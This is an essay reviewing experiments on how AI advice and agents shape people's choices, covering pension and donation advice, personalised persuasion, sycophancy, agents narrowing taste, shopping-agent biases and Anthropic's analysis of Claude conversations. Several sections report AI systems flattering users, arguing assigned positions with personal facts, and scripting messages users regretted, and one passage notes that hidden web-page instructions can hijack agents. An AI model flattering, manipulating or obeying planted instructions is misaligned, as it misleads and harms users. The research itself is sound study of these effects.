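One way to separate the effect of advice from what people would have done anyway is to give similar people opposite advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who chose the investments in their own workplace pensions. The employees divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven funds, then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their own. They received a real bonus based on how their final portfolio did in a simulation.

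Half of the participants saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both models were among the best available when the experiment ran in spring 2024 but are now obsolete. Their age hardly affects the main result, because Choi and colleagues tested the effect of two fixed portfolios and didn't tell participants which model had produced them.

To measure how much of the advice got through, they placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations. Let A be the aggressive recommendation, C the cautious one and p a participant's portfolio, each written as a list of eleven percentages. The position of p is

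position(p) = (A − C) · (p − C) / ‖A − C‖²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the denominator is the sum of the squared differences between A and C. The cautious portfolio has a position of 0 and the aggressive one has a position of 1. After adjusting for where people started, the two groups ended 0.37 apart, so about 37 per cent of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's choices. For example, the aggressive portfolio put 30 per cent of the money into one very risky fund, and the cautious one put in 5 per cent. At the average rate, the groups' allocations to that fund would differ by about nine percentage points.

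Most people partly followed the AI's recommendation. About 81 per cent revised their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, on average about half of the way. The portfolio each person saw was chosen at random, so the two groups presumably started with much the same appetite for risk, but they ended up bearing different amounts of it.

Half of each group also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. If people were changing their minds for reasons, one might expect the explanation to matter. The share that passed through was 32 per cent without the explanation and 41 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that reasons made no difference, because the estimate is imprecise and because a recommendation from a system that has examined the same table of returns is already some reason to reconsider.

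A preference shift seems the least likely explanation. People decided within minutes of seeing the advice, and they may simply have changed their opinion of some funds. Probably few of them had a definite preference between putting 10 per cent of a portfolio in a fund and putting in 15 per cent. Like the gamblers in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, they may have formed a preference while answering, with the AI's numbers in the next column.

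### Advice that left donations unchanged

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no such effect on a decision about donating to charity. They studied 572 people, about 150 of whom served as advisers. The rest entered a lottery for a real prize of £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

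People who talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a person and £30.40 for those who decided alone. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Yet people rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Choi and colleagues compared the effects of opposite recommendations. If they had averaged everyone together, the shifts towards risk and towards caution would have partly cancelled out, making the advice look weaker than it was. Maier and colleagues compared averages, and their AI affirmed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. An adviser that agrees with both generous and stingy people won't move the average much.

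The AI's suggestions also resembled those of the human advisers. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. But when the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The model seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to, so researchers may learn little about how a model will advise someone by testing it in isolation.

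People probably also have firmer views about giving away £97 than about eleven unfamiliar funds. The amount they said they would give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave afterwards. Still, the null result is not very secure, because in a comparison of AI advice with no advice, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

### Arguments fitted to the person

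Mara's assistant knows far more about her than ChatGPT-5.5 knew about the donors. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested what such knowledge adds to an argument. They asked 240 US investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, talk with GPT-5.4 (also since overtaken by newer models), and then rank the companies again. No ranking was clearly correct. The researchers assigned the AI a ranking to argue for in advance, rotating through all six possible orders.

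In half of the conversations, the AI tied every reply to a fact about the person's life, such as their job, household or income, and drew on what they valued. Separately, it adapted its way of talking to the person's personality in half of the conversations. The company facts and the order of the argument were the same in every conversation. There was no group without AI advice, so the experiment measures what personalisation adds to that advice.

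When the AI used personal facts, 59.2 per cent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent when it didn't. Using personal facts also moved people further towards the ranking the AI was defending. Adapting its manner had a smaller effect (53.3 against 40.8 per cent), which was no longer significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

Facts about a person's life can be good reasons for a choice. Someone who will need her savings in three years, for example, should probably avoid a volatile stock. But in this experiment the AI had to use the same personal facts to support whichever ranking came up. It might tell a teacher who valued security that her circumstances favoured Company A, when if she had arrived a little later it would have told her they favoured Company C. So the additional changes of mind came from persuasion that did not depend on which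 company suited the person better.

People who got the personal arguments noticed their effect, reporting more influence on their decision (5.20 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't rate the AI as more correct, likeable or trustworthy. People who had started furthest from the AI's ranking moved towards it the most, even though they were the least inclined to think it was right. This is partly arithmetic, because someone who already agrees can't move any closer, but the result still counts against the hope that awareness protects people. Buijsman and colleagues made awareness of a change a minimum condition for its authenticity, and these investors could meet that condition and still end up with a ranking that had been assigned to them by rotation.

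But the change may have been superficial. Nobody invested any money, and everyone ranked the companies again straight after the conversation. Personal facts changed the order of people's rankings but had almost no effect on how likely they said they were to invest in each company, with no detectable increase for the AI's favourite.

### Flattery and the other side of a quarrel

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for excessive agreement or flattery from an AI. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The human replies came largely from the discussion site Reddit, and Maier and colleagues object that people there like to argue. But in the donation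 experiment, the AI and human advisers had similar instructions, and the AI was still more agreeable.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma and read a single reply. There, neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a detectable difference.

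Flattery seems more likely to strengthen an existing inclination than to replace it. People who describe a quarrel usually take their own side already, and flattering replies endorse that view. However, the comparison was with frank advice that challenged people, not with no conversation, so some of the gap may come from the frank advice softening their views. Participants who imagined someone else's dilemma also had no grudge of their own to strengthen.

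Hardening can also change what a person does, because people in a quarrel often want more than one thing. Suppose Mara is angry with her sister but also wants to make up. If a chatbot tells her that her anger is justified, she may not call, although the anger was entirely her own. If she doesn't call but values the relationship more than winning the argument, she has acted against her values and fails Watson's test.

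An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* suggests how this happens. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view. This is a problem on Westlund's account of autonomy, because Mara would become surer of her reasons after facing fewer objections to them.

People nevertheless trusted the flattering model more and were more eager to use it again, which fits Carroll and colleagues' warning about training on user ratings. A company could also mistake such a model for one that respects people's wishes, because users would leave more convinced of the views they arrived with.

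### A month of confiding in a chatbot

Luettgau, Choi, Maier, Rahman and Cheng measured what people did, intended or thought after a single conversation or recommendation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. The researchers, working with OpenAI, had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, using GPT-4o, which has since been superseded. They randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after, they asked people whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both for talking about personal issues. The analysis covers 981 people.

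| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

This is more direct evidence of a preference shift than the other trials provide. The researchers asked participants about the preference itself, using the same question at the start and end of the month. The non-personal group used the same chatbot on the same schedule, so general familiarity with it can't explain the difference. Participants could also choose both the chatbot and humans, yet the share of the personal group who chose a human fell by ten percentage points.

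The groups differed at the start more than one would expect from random assignment. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis, and the kinds of people who dropped out may have differed between groups. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers. A gap that arose by chance would also tend to shrink when people answered again, but this one grew.

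The cause of the shift is less clear. People may have wanted comfort all along and learned that a chatbot could provide some. In two shorter experiments by the same researchers, people who spent five minutes telling an AI about an emotional experience then thought more highly of the support it could give, even if they had asked for a human. That would be a new belief about where to find comfort, like Mara's belief that linen lasts longer. It less easily explains why fewer people chose humans, since learning that a chatbot can be comforting gives people no reason to think worse of their friends. Some people may have got used to a listener that is always available and never brings up problems of its own.

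The results of the shorter experiments also depend heavily on the comparison group. Afterwards, 70 per cent of people who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a human stranger. By the paper's counts, 68 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second had wanted an AI to begin with. The final gap overstates the pull towards AI, because most of it came from people who had tried talking to a stranger and become more willing to do it again. The month-long trial avoids this problem because its comparison group also talked to a chatbot.

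The month-long trial did not establish whether people actually confided less in their friends, or whether the new preference lasted once the daily reminders stopped. It also concerns whom people want to talk to, not the partner or job they might want after taking the advice. If Mara came to prefer discussing her career with a chatbot, her idea of a good career might not change, but it would probably be more exposed to the chatbot's influence and less to her friends'.

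### Asking people whether the change is theirs

Researchers need self-reports on this subject. Frankfurt's test requires that Mara accept her own desire, and only she can say whether she does, since her behaviour could be the same either way. The trials mostly asked people what they had done, believed or preferred. Their answers don't show whether they were glad to have changed. Someone in the 28-day trial might now prefer talking to ChatGPT to talking to her sister, and wish she didn't. Researchers could find this out by asking people whether they want to have the preference they just reported.

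People's reports of what influenced them are less reliable. In the stock experiment, the reports were roughly right, since people who felt more influenced had moved further on average. In the donation experiment, people advised by the AI said it had changed their minds somewhat more than people with human advisers did, but the two groups' donations did not differ. The choice-blindness experiments give another reason for caution, because participants readily explained choices they had never made.

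Christman's test requires a person to learn how her preference arose before she judges it, a step that an ordinary questionnaire leaves out. The stock experiment came close to including it. At the end, Rahman and colleagues told participants that the AI's ranking had been assigned in advance, but they did not then ask for a third ranking, which would have shown who kept the new order and who felt tricked and went back to the old one.

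Short follow-ups also can't establish that a lasting change is authentic. A change that disappears within a week was probably compliance or a passing mood, which a second measurement in the existing trials could detect. But a change may last because the chatbot is still available every evening. Elster's comparison would require people to give up the chatbot for a few months and then say whom they would rather talk to.

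The trials also can't rule out slow effects. A shift too small to detect in a month could be large after two years. Effects could also shrink over time, since confiding in a chatbot may lose some of its appeal once it is no longer new.

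## What changes when an AI agent chooses in a person's place

In the trials of chatbot advice, people made the final choice themselves, but Mara's assistant buys a coat or plays a song without her choosing it. If the assistant tends to pick popular or familiar things, her clothes and music will tend to be popular or familiar too, whether or not she prefers them that way.

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid et al., 2025) compared agents' choices with people's own. The title borrows from the journalist Kashmir Hill, who let AI make her decisions and complained that it seemed to be making her conventional.

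### Distinctiveness and diversity

Distinctiveness is how unusual a person's choices are compared with other people's. Matz and colleagues measured it by reversing the median popularity of the chosen items. In their Facebook data, 12,353 people followed Eminem's page and 69 followed Edith Piaf's, so choosing Piaf is more distinctive.

Diversity is how much one person's choices differ from each other. Topical diversity measures how evenly they spread across k categories. If pᵢ is the share of choices in category i, the formula is

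H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k

Suppose Mara picks eight films from a catalogue with four genres. If she takes two from each, every share is 1/4, the numerator is 2, and dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives the maximum score of 1. Four dramas, two comedies and one film from each of the other two genres score 1.75 / 2 = 0.875. Four dramas and four comedies score 0.5, and eight dramas score 0, even if they come from eight different countries.

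Matz and colleagues also measured what they call psychological diversity. For Facebook pages, they averaged the personality scores of each page's followers and calculated how much these averages varied across a person's pages. They had no such scores for films, books and podcasts, so they measured how much the written descriptions differed in meaning, which includes differences in plot and setting as well as psychological ones.

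### Choosing between pages people already followed

The first study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers drew 50 random pairs of pages the user followed and had GPT-4o choose one from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the user. A personalised agent received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. For comparison, the researchers also picked a page from each pair at random.

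The generic agent's picks were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than the random picks, and the personalised agent's were 0.08 less distinctive. The personalised agent reduced topical diversity by 0.31 and the generic agent reduced it by 0.21. The personalised agent also reduced psychological diversity by 0.09, while the generic agent raised it by 0.12. These effects are small by the usual conventions.

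The random baseline makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose Mara follows fifty ambient artists and fifty guitar bands, paired at random. About half of the pairs will contain one of each. If a coin toss decides every pair, her picks will be split about evenly and their topical diversity will be near 1. If she slightly prefers ambient and chooses it whenever she can, about 75 per cent of her picks will be ambient and topical diversity will fall to 0.81. Her own choices would then count as a narrowing of her taste. Matz and colleagues say that the baseline isn't meant to reconstruct how users decided. The study shows that the agents had consistent leanings, but not that these were stronger than the users' own would have been.

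### Agents compared with people

The second study fixes this by having people choose. Its 348 participants each picked 10 to 15 items from 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts on sites built to look like streaming and shopping services. Agents running on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then picked the same number for each person. One agent had no information about the person, one had a profile drawn from the person's ChatGPT history, one had the list of items the person had just picked, and one had both the profile and the list. Agents given the list had to choose other titles. Each agent chose in two ways, all items at once and one at a time.

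The table gives the difference between each agent's choices and people's own, in standard deviations. A minus sign means the agent scored lower than the people did.

| What the agent knew, and how it chose | Distinctiveness | Topical diversity | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Nothing, one at a time | −2.44 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| Chat profile, all at once | +0.74 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
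| Chat profile, one at a time | +0.57 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| Person's picks, all at once | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Person's picks, one at a time | +0.49 | −1.58 | −1.04 |
| Both, all at once | +0.69 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Both, one at a time | +0.71 | −0.83 | −0.65 |

Differences of 0.04 or less could easily be due to chance. When choosing all at once, the generic agent picked much more popular but also more varied items than people did, which is a sensible way to recommend films to a stranger. The agent with a chat profile picked more unusual items than people chose for themselves, and the items' descriptions were less varied.

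Choosing one item at a time reduced both kinds of diversity for every agent. In their summary, Matz and colleagues say it also reduced distinctiveness, but their figures show this clearly only for the first two agents, and the agent that knew the person's picks became more distinctive.

That agent is also the most similar to Mara's music service, which plays songs one after another based on what she has played before. In the one-at-a-time version, the prompt listed each title the agent picked among the person's previous choices, so after a few rounds the agent was partly basing its picks on its own earlier ones. Its topical diversity fell 1.58 standard deviations below people's own within about a dozen picks, without any human having responded to them.

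The researchers also varied the order of the items, using a random order, a generic ranking by ChatGPT, or a ranking personalised for each participant. The order had almost no effect on how distinctive or diverse participants' choices were, apart from a small difference in distinctiveness between the random and personalised orders. However, participants could browse all 150 items, which nobody can do with a real music catalogue. The order may also have influenced which titles they picked without changing these averages.

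Most personalised agents also failed to preserve differences between people. Participants with unusual or varied tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual or varied picks from their agents. The exception was the agent with access to their actual picks, especially when it chose everything at once. A profile can include the fact that someone is a nurse with two children without indicating how unusual or varied her tastes are.

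### Whether a popular or narrow choice is less one's own

Matz and colleagues warn that agents may diminish what makes individuals unique, but distinctiveness and diversity don't measure authenticity. Random picks from the catalogue, which reflected nobody's preferences, were 0.98 standard deviations more distinctive than people's own choices and scored higher on both measures of diversity.

Distinctiveness also depends on what other people choose. If a million people discovered Edith Piaf, a lifelong fan's taste would become less distinctive but no less her own. Someone can love *Titanic* for the same reasons as everybody else, and an agent that chose an obscure Hungarian drama for her instead would raise her distinctiveness score without giving her what she wanted. So the agent that picked more unusual items than people did may have represented them no better than one that picked too many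 hits.

Narrowness doesn't make a preference inauthentic either. Mele's hard-working philosopher Ann leads a very narrow life, yet he counts her values as her own.

How the choice came to be popular or narrow matters more. If Mara watches a hit because she likes films her friends will want to discuss, the choice expresses something about her. A generic agent would pick the same hit for anybody, so its pick suits her only by luck. If her listening narrows because an agent keeps extending its own earlier picks, she hasn't decided to specialise, whereas Ann did.

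Losing variety can also make a preference harder to test, because Elster's comparison and Dworkin's requirement that a person be able to question her desires both depend on knowing some alternatives. Mara's love of ambient music could be entirely authentic and still become harder for her to examine as she hears less of other music.

The study only compared lists, and nobody had to watch the films an agent picked, so it doesn't show whether people would have accepted the agents' choices. Researchers could follow up by giving people both lists without saying who or what chose each one, then asking a month later which list they were glad to have had.

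### The likeliest choice and the wish to explore

An agent can predict each choice as well as possible and still misrepresent the person. Suppose Mara, choosing for herself, would play ambient music on 60 per cent of mornings and guitar bands on 40 per cent, with no predictable pattern. An agent that always plays ambient matches her choice 60 per cent of the time. An agent that chooses at random in the same proportions as Mara matches it only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. A company that judged agents by how often they matched her choices would therefore pick the one that never plays guitar bands.

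Copying the proportions in Mara's record would preserve her current mix of music, but it wouldn't reflect a wish to explore. When she tries folk music for the first time, nothing in her record favours it. She may be bored, or suspect that she could grow to like it, as Callard's student suspects of classical music. Matz and colleagues suggest giving users a dial for exploration. With one, Mara could ask for one unfamiliar song in five, but she would still have to say what kind of unfamiliar music interests her or leave that to the agent too.

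Agents aren't very good at predicting individual choices. Researchers test this with "digital twins", language models given personal information and asked to answer as a particular person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, finances and reasoning. It then compared each person's answers with their twin's in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a job.

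To score accuracy, they divided the average error by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
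| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The twins were 75 per cent accurate, but a model given no information about the person did nearly as well. The correlation of 0.20 is more informative, because it measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. It accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than those of the people they imitated and tended towards stereotypes.

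An earlier study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across many questions for one person. A twin can score well on that measure by reproducing preferences that nearly everyone shares. Accuracy also varied with the language model used, ranging from 0.55 to 0.69 on a pricing task in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026).

These twins learned from questionnaires, and most of the test questions were unlike the ones in those questionnaires. An assistant with two years of Mara's purchases should predict her next coat better than the twins predicted the test answers. But it would be less reliable if it used her coats and playlists to infer what sort of job she wants.

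### What shopping agents favour

When instructions and personal information don't settle a choice, something else has to determine it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* with a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked agents to buy something suitable for a typical person and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The main results cover Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer models.

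They modelled each choice by giving product j a score Uⱼ, which adds up the effects of its features. The probability of choosing it is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

For Claude, the label "Overall Pick" added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. If Claude would otherwise choose a product 10 per cent of the time, the label would raise its odds from 0.11 to 0.32, which is a probability of 24 per cent. With the other models, the label would raise the probability from 10 per cent to 20 and 43 per cent. The label "Sponsored" would lower it from 10 per cent to between 7.9 and 8.9 per cent.

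All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a product could cost roughly twice as much in the top row as in the bottom row and still sell as often. Agents almost never broke an explicit rule about budget, colour or brand. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it, but telling them to ignore position had little effect.

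If Mara asks for a black coat under $200, she will probably get one, but which one may depend partly on where it appears on the page. People are also influenced by position and labels, and the experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show that agents are more biased than shoppers. But a person who favours the top row usually sees the other rows too. An agent's choices can also change without any change in the shopper, as when an update to Gemini switched it from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

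Sellers can exploit these leanings. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. In three-quarters of the tests this made no significant difference, but in some of the others the product's share of sales rose by more than 20 percentage points. A reworded description that Mara never reads could therefore change which coat she gets.

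### Who pays for the agent

The companies behind agents may also have reasons to favour some purchases. ChatGPT's agents pay through a Wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and is initially open to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). It expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time.

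OpenAI's previous attempt, Instant Checkout, worked differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s ‘Instant Checkout’ Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT* reports that it was free for users, while merchants paid a small fee for each completed purchase. The fee was not supposed to affect prices or which products ChatGPT showed. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout. The article also says that nearly 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, while 1.2 billion use it each week. Most users therefore pay nothing, which gives OpenAI a reason to look for other income.

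A fee on completed purchases would reward the company when people buy something, even if it never affected how products were ranked. Mara wants to spend less on clothes, so in many weeks her best choice is to buy nothing, which would earn the company nothing. A percentage fee would also make expensive coats more profitable than cheap ones. A subscription avoids these incentives, though it gives the company a reason to keep her subscribed, which is only roughly the same as serving her well.

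Advertisers would have good reason to pay for influence over a chatbot. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books. When a chatbot actively promoted randomly selected sponsored books, people chose them substantially more often than when the books had ordinary sponsored places in search results. Among participants who could later exchange their book for a dollar, the share who did so did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The promoted books may have suited them just as well, or a dollar may have been too little to reveal any regret.

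These participants at least knew which book they were choosing. Manchon (2026) points out in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that a shopper who gets a short list from an agent can't tell whether a seller paid for placement. Mara's agent could avoid products labelled "Sponsored" on a shop's page while its own provider took money from other sellers, and she wouldn't be able to tell.

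### Agents that work for the user

None of these leanings is inevitable, and the usual alternative to an agent, a platform's feed, has leanings of its own. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* that agents could serve people better than feeds do. They focus on news and social media, but much of the argument also applies to music and shopping.

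The argument relies on a distinction between revealed preferences and considered ones. Considered preferences are what people would choose if they had enough information and self-control and a richer set of options. An agent can discuss these with the user and record them in ordinary language. If Mara found the line "prefers ambient music" in her profile, she could change it to "likes ambient music for work, wants to hear new bands at weekends". She could also ask why the agent had chosen a song. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls such agents "Attention Guardians".

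They also argue that such agents would weaken the platforms' power. A conventional recommender improves as it collects data on more people's behaviour, which favours the biggest company. A language model can assess an article from its text, without data on who else clicked on it. Small companies or individuals could therefore run their own agents, perhaps eventually on their own devices, and gather material from many sites at once. Mara could then leave an agent that served her badly without losing access to her friends' posts.

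Platforms may block such agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser that shops on Amazon's site for users, and a judge blocked the browser. Manchon reports that an appeals court lifted that order in August 2026, reasoning that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, though the case continues. Lazar and colleagues also accept that hidden instructions on web pages can hijack agents, and that companies could use agents to control people's lives more closely than platforms do now.

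Another difficulty is that the personalised agents in the study by Matz and colleagues narrowed people's choices without any company steering them. Lazar and colleagues expect that users could prevent this by asking for variety. That is plausible because the shopping agents responded well to instructions about price, but they also kept favouring the top row after being told not to. Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether agents would follow a request for variety over two years of daily picks.

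The editable profile seems the strongest part of the proposal. The digital twins could only predict people's views from old questionnaires, whereas Mara could correct a mistake as soon as she noticed it. But making corrections takes effort, and Mara started using an assistant partly so that she could stop thinking about coats. Lazar and colleagues admit that there is no easy solution to this burden on users.

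## What records of chatbot conversations show

Researchers set the tasks for the shopping agents and digital twins, so those studies can't show what people delegate outside an experiment. Companies that run chatbots have records of this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of the AI company Anthropic and three colleagues classified about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that risked leaving people with false beliefs, or with value judgements or actions that weren't really theirs. Outsiders can't check the transcripts, but the team published its rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis.

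### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, a man is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade him that the forest is only scrubland. It might press him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest he cares about. Or he might see the forest accurately and value it, but run out of time and submit a chatbot-written comment that misrepresents his values.

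By values they mean guiding principles that hold across many situations, as opposed to "shallow preferences". They think each person has to discover their own, so a chatbot that substituted its values for the user's could disempower the user even if its values were excellent. Mara's liking for ambient music isn't a value by this definition, and a change in it would matter only if it conflicted with something deeper, such as her loyalty to local musicians. Similarly, a sailor who starts using GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars hasn't been disempowered, because losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or live by their values.

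This account resembles Watson's test, which also compares what people do with what they value, but it leaves out much of what relational theories require. Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. Oshana would disagree, because a prisoner has no power over how he lives.

A transcript seldom reveals the user's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for harm. They compare the situation to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about the illness. That control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly. Similarly, a conversation has this potential if the user hands over a moral judgement or a value-laden decision to the chatbot, whether or not the result suits them.

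### How the classification worked

A small language model first screened out conversations with little relevance to the question, such as ordinary coding help. That left 110,233, about 7 per cent of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe on the three measures. It also rated four conditions that might raise the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

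Under the rating instructions, a chatbot that tells Mara to take a job because she said she values stability is applying her own values. If it instead tells her to take the job because it pays more, and she never said pay was her priority, it has introduced a value she hasn't endorsed.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used software to group similar conversations and a language model to summarise each group. This let them study patterns without reading the conversations. The phrases quoted in the summaries are illustrations rather than users' exact words, and the summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts.

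Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against a person's labels for 50 conversations. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. This agreement is decent, but 50 conversations are far too few to validate counts of rare events. The study found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140. If Opus had wrongly rated 1 per cent of the screened conversations as severe, that alone would have produced about 1,100. In a separate test, the screening model erred in the other direction, discarding about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full ratings would have flagged as moderate or severe. The rates are best read as rough estimates.

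### How often it happened

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are below one in a thousand on every measure, but the threshold is high. For actions, a severe rating describes people who outsource major decisions across their lives or can't manage basic activities without asking the chatbot. A moderate rating, which is closer to ordinary delegation, typically takes about three requests for direction in one conversation, each answered with a specific instruction. At this level, distorted actions are the most common of the three risks.

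The rates also vary widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one measure, compared with about 5 per cent on health and less than 1 per cent on software. Software accounted for around 40 per cent of all conversations, which lowers the overall rates.

These rates are per conversation, not per person. If moderate cases were spread evenly, someone who talked to Claude once a day would have about three conversations a year with moderate potential for distorted actions. More likely, a small group of people accounts for most cases, but the researchers didn't link conversations by the same user, so they couldn't check this or detect a slow change like Mara's. Each request for a song or a coat would look trivial, and no single transcript would cover two years.

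### Messages sent word for word

In conversations that risked distorting someone's actions, Claude had most often written a complete script for them. Most of these scripts concerned personal relationships, and careers were the next most common subject. In one group of conversations, people asked Claude what to say before nearly every message they sent to a romantic interest. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three to four hours before replying. Users appeared to send each text with few or no changes, then came back for the next one.

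People asked for help with messages long before chatbots, and a shy person may find that a chatbot's draft says what she means better than she could. But people often find out what they feel by looking for the words, and someone who asks for a draft every time misses that chance. Slovic argued that people construct some preferences only when someone asks. If so, a message from a man Mara has met twice is an occasion for her to decide whether she likes him, and an assistant that replies "I'd love to see you again" makes that decision before she has considered it.

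Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, which they call actualised distortion. They found actualised distortion of people's actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270. In one group of roughly 50 cases, people had sent partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately. The summary illustrates their reactions with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

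### Asking the chatbot for permission

Some users explicitly ranked the AI's judgement above their own, which Sharma and colleagues call authority projection. Asking for help twenty times didn't count unless the user also said something like "you know better than me". Anthropic reports that about one conversation in 3,900 reached the severe level. Most often people treated Claude as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked its permission to eat or sleep.

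Garnett distinguishes between following an expert and obeying someone's wishes. A person who asks which of two contracts is safer is relying on the chatbot's judgement. A person who asks whether she may go to bed seems to want permission, which puts her closer to the Deferential Wife. But some of these people were role-playing, according to the summaries. In the second most common pattern in this category, users demanded that Claude call *them* master, the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

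Signs of actual harm were more common in conversations with more authority projection. The same language model made both ratings from the same transcript, which weakens this evidence. A message such as "I submit, tell me what to do" could raise both ratings.

### What regret can detect

The study found no actualised distortion of value judgements in the December sample, but Sharma and colleagues explain that this doesn't show there was none. Their method could detect it only if people recognised the change and said so in the same conversation, and people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before they notice. The classifier was also hard to test because the researchers found no confirmed cases.

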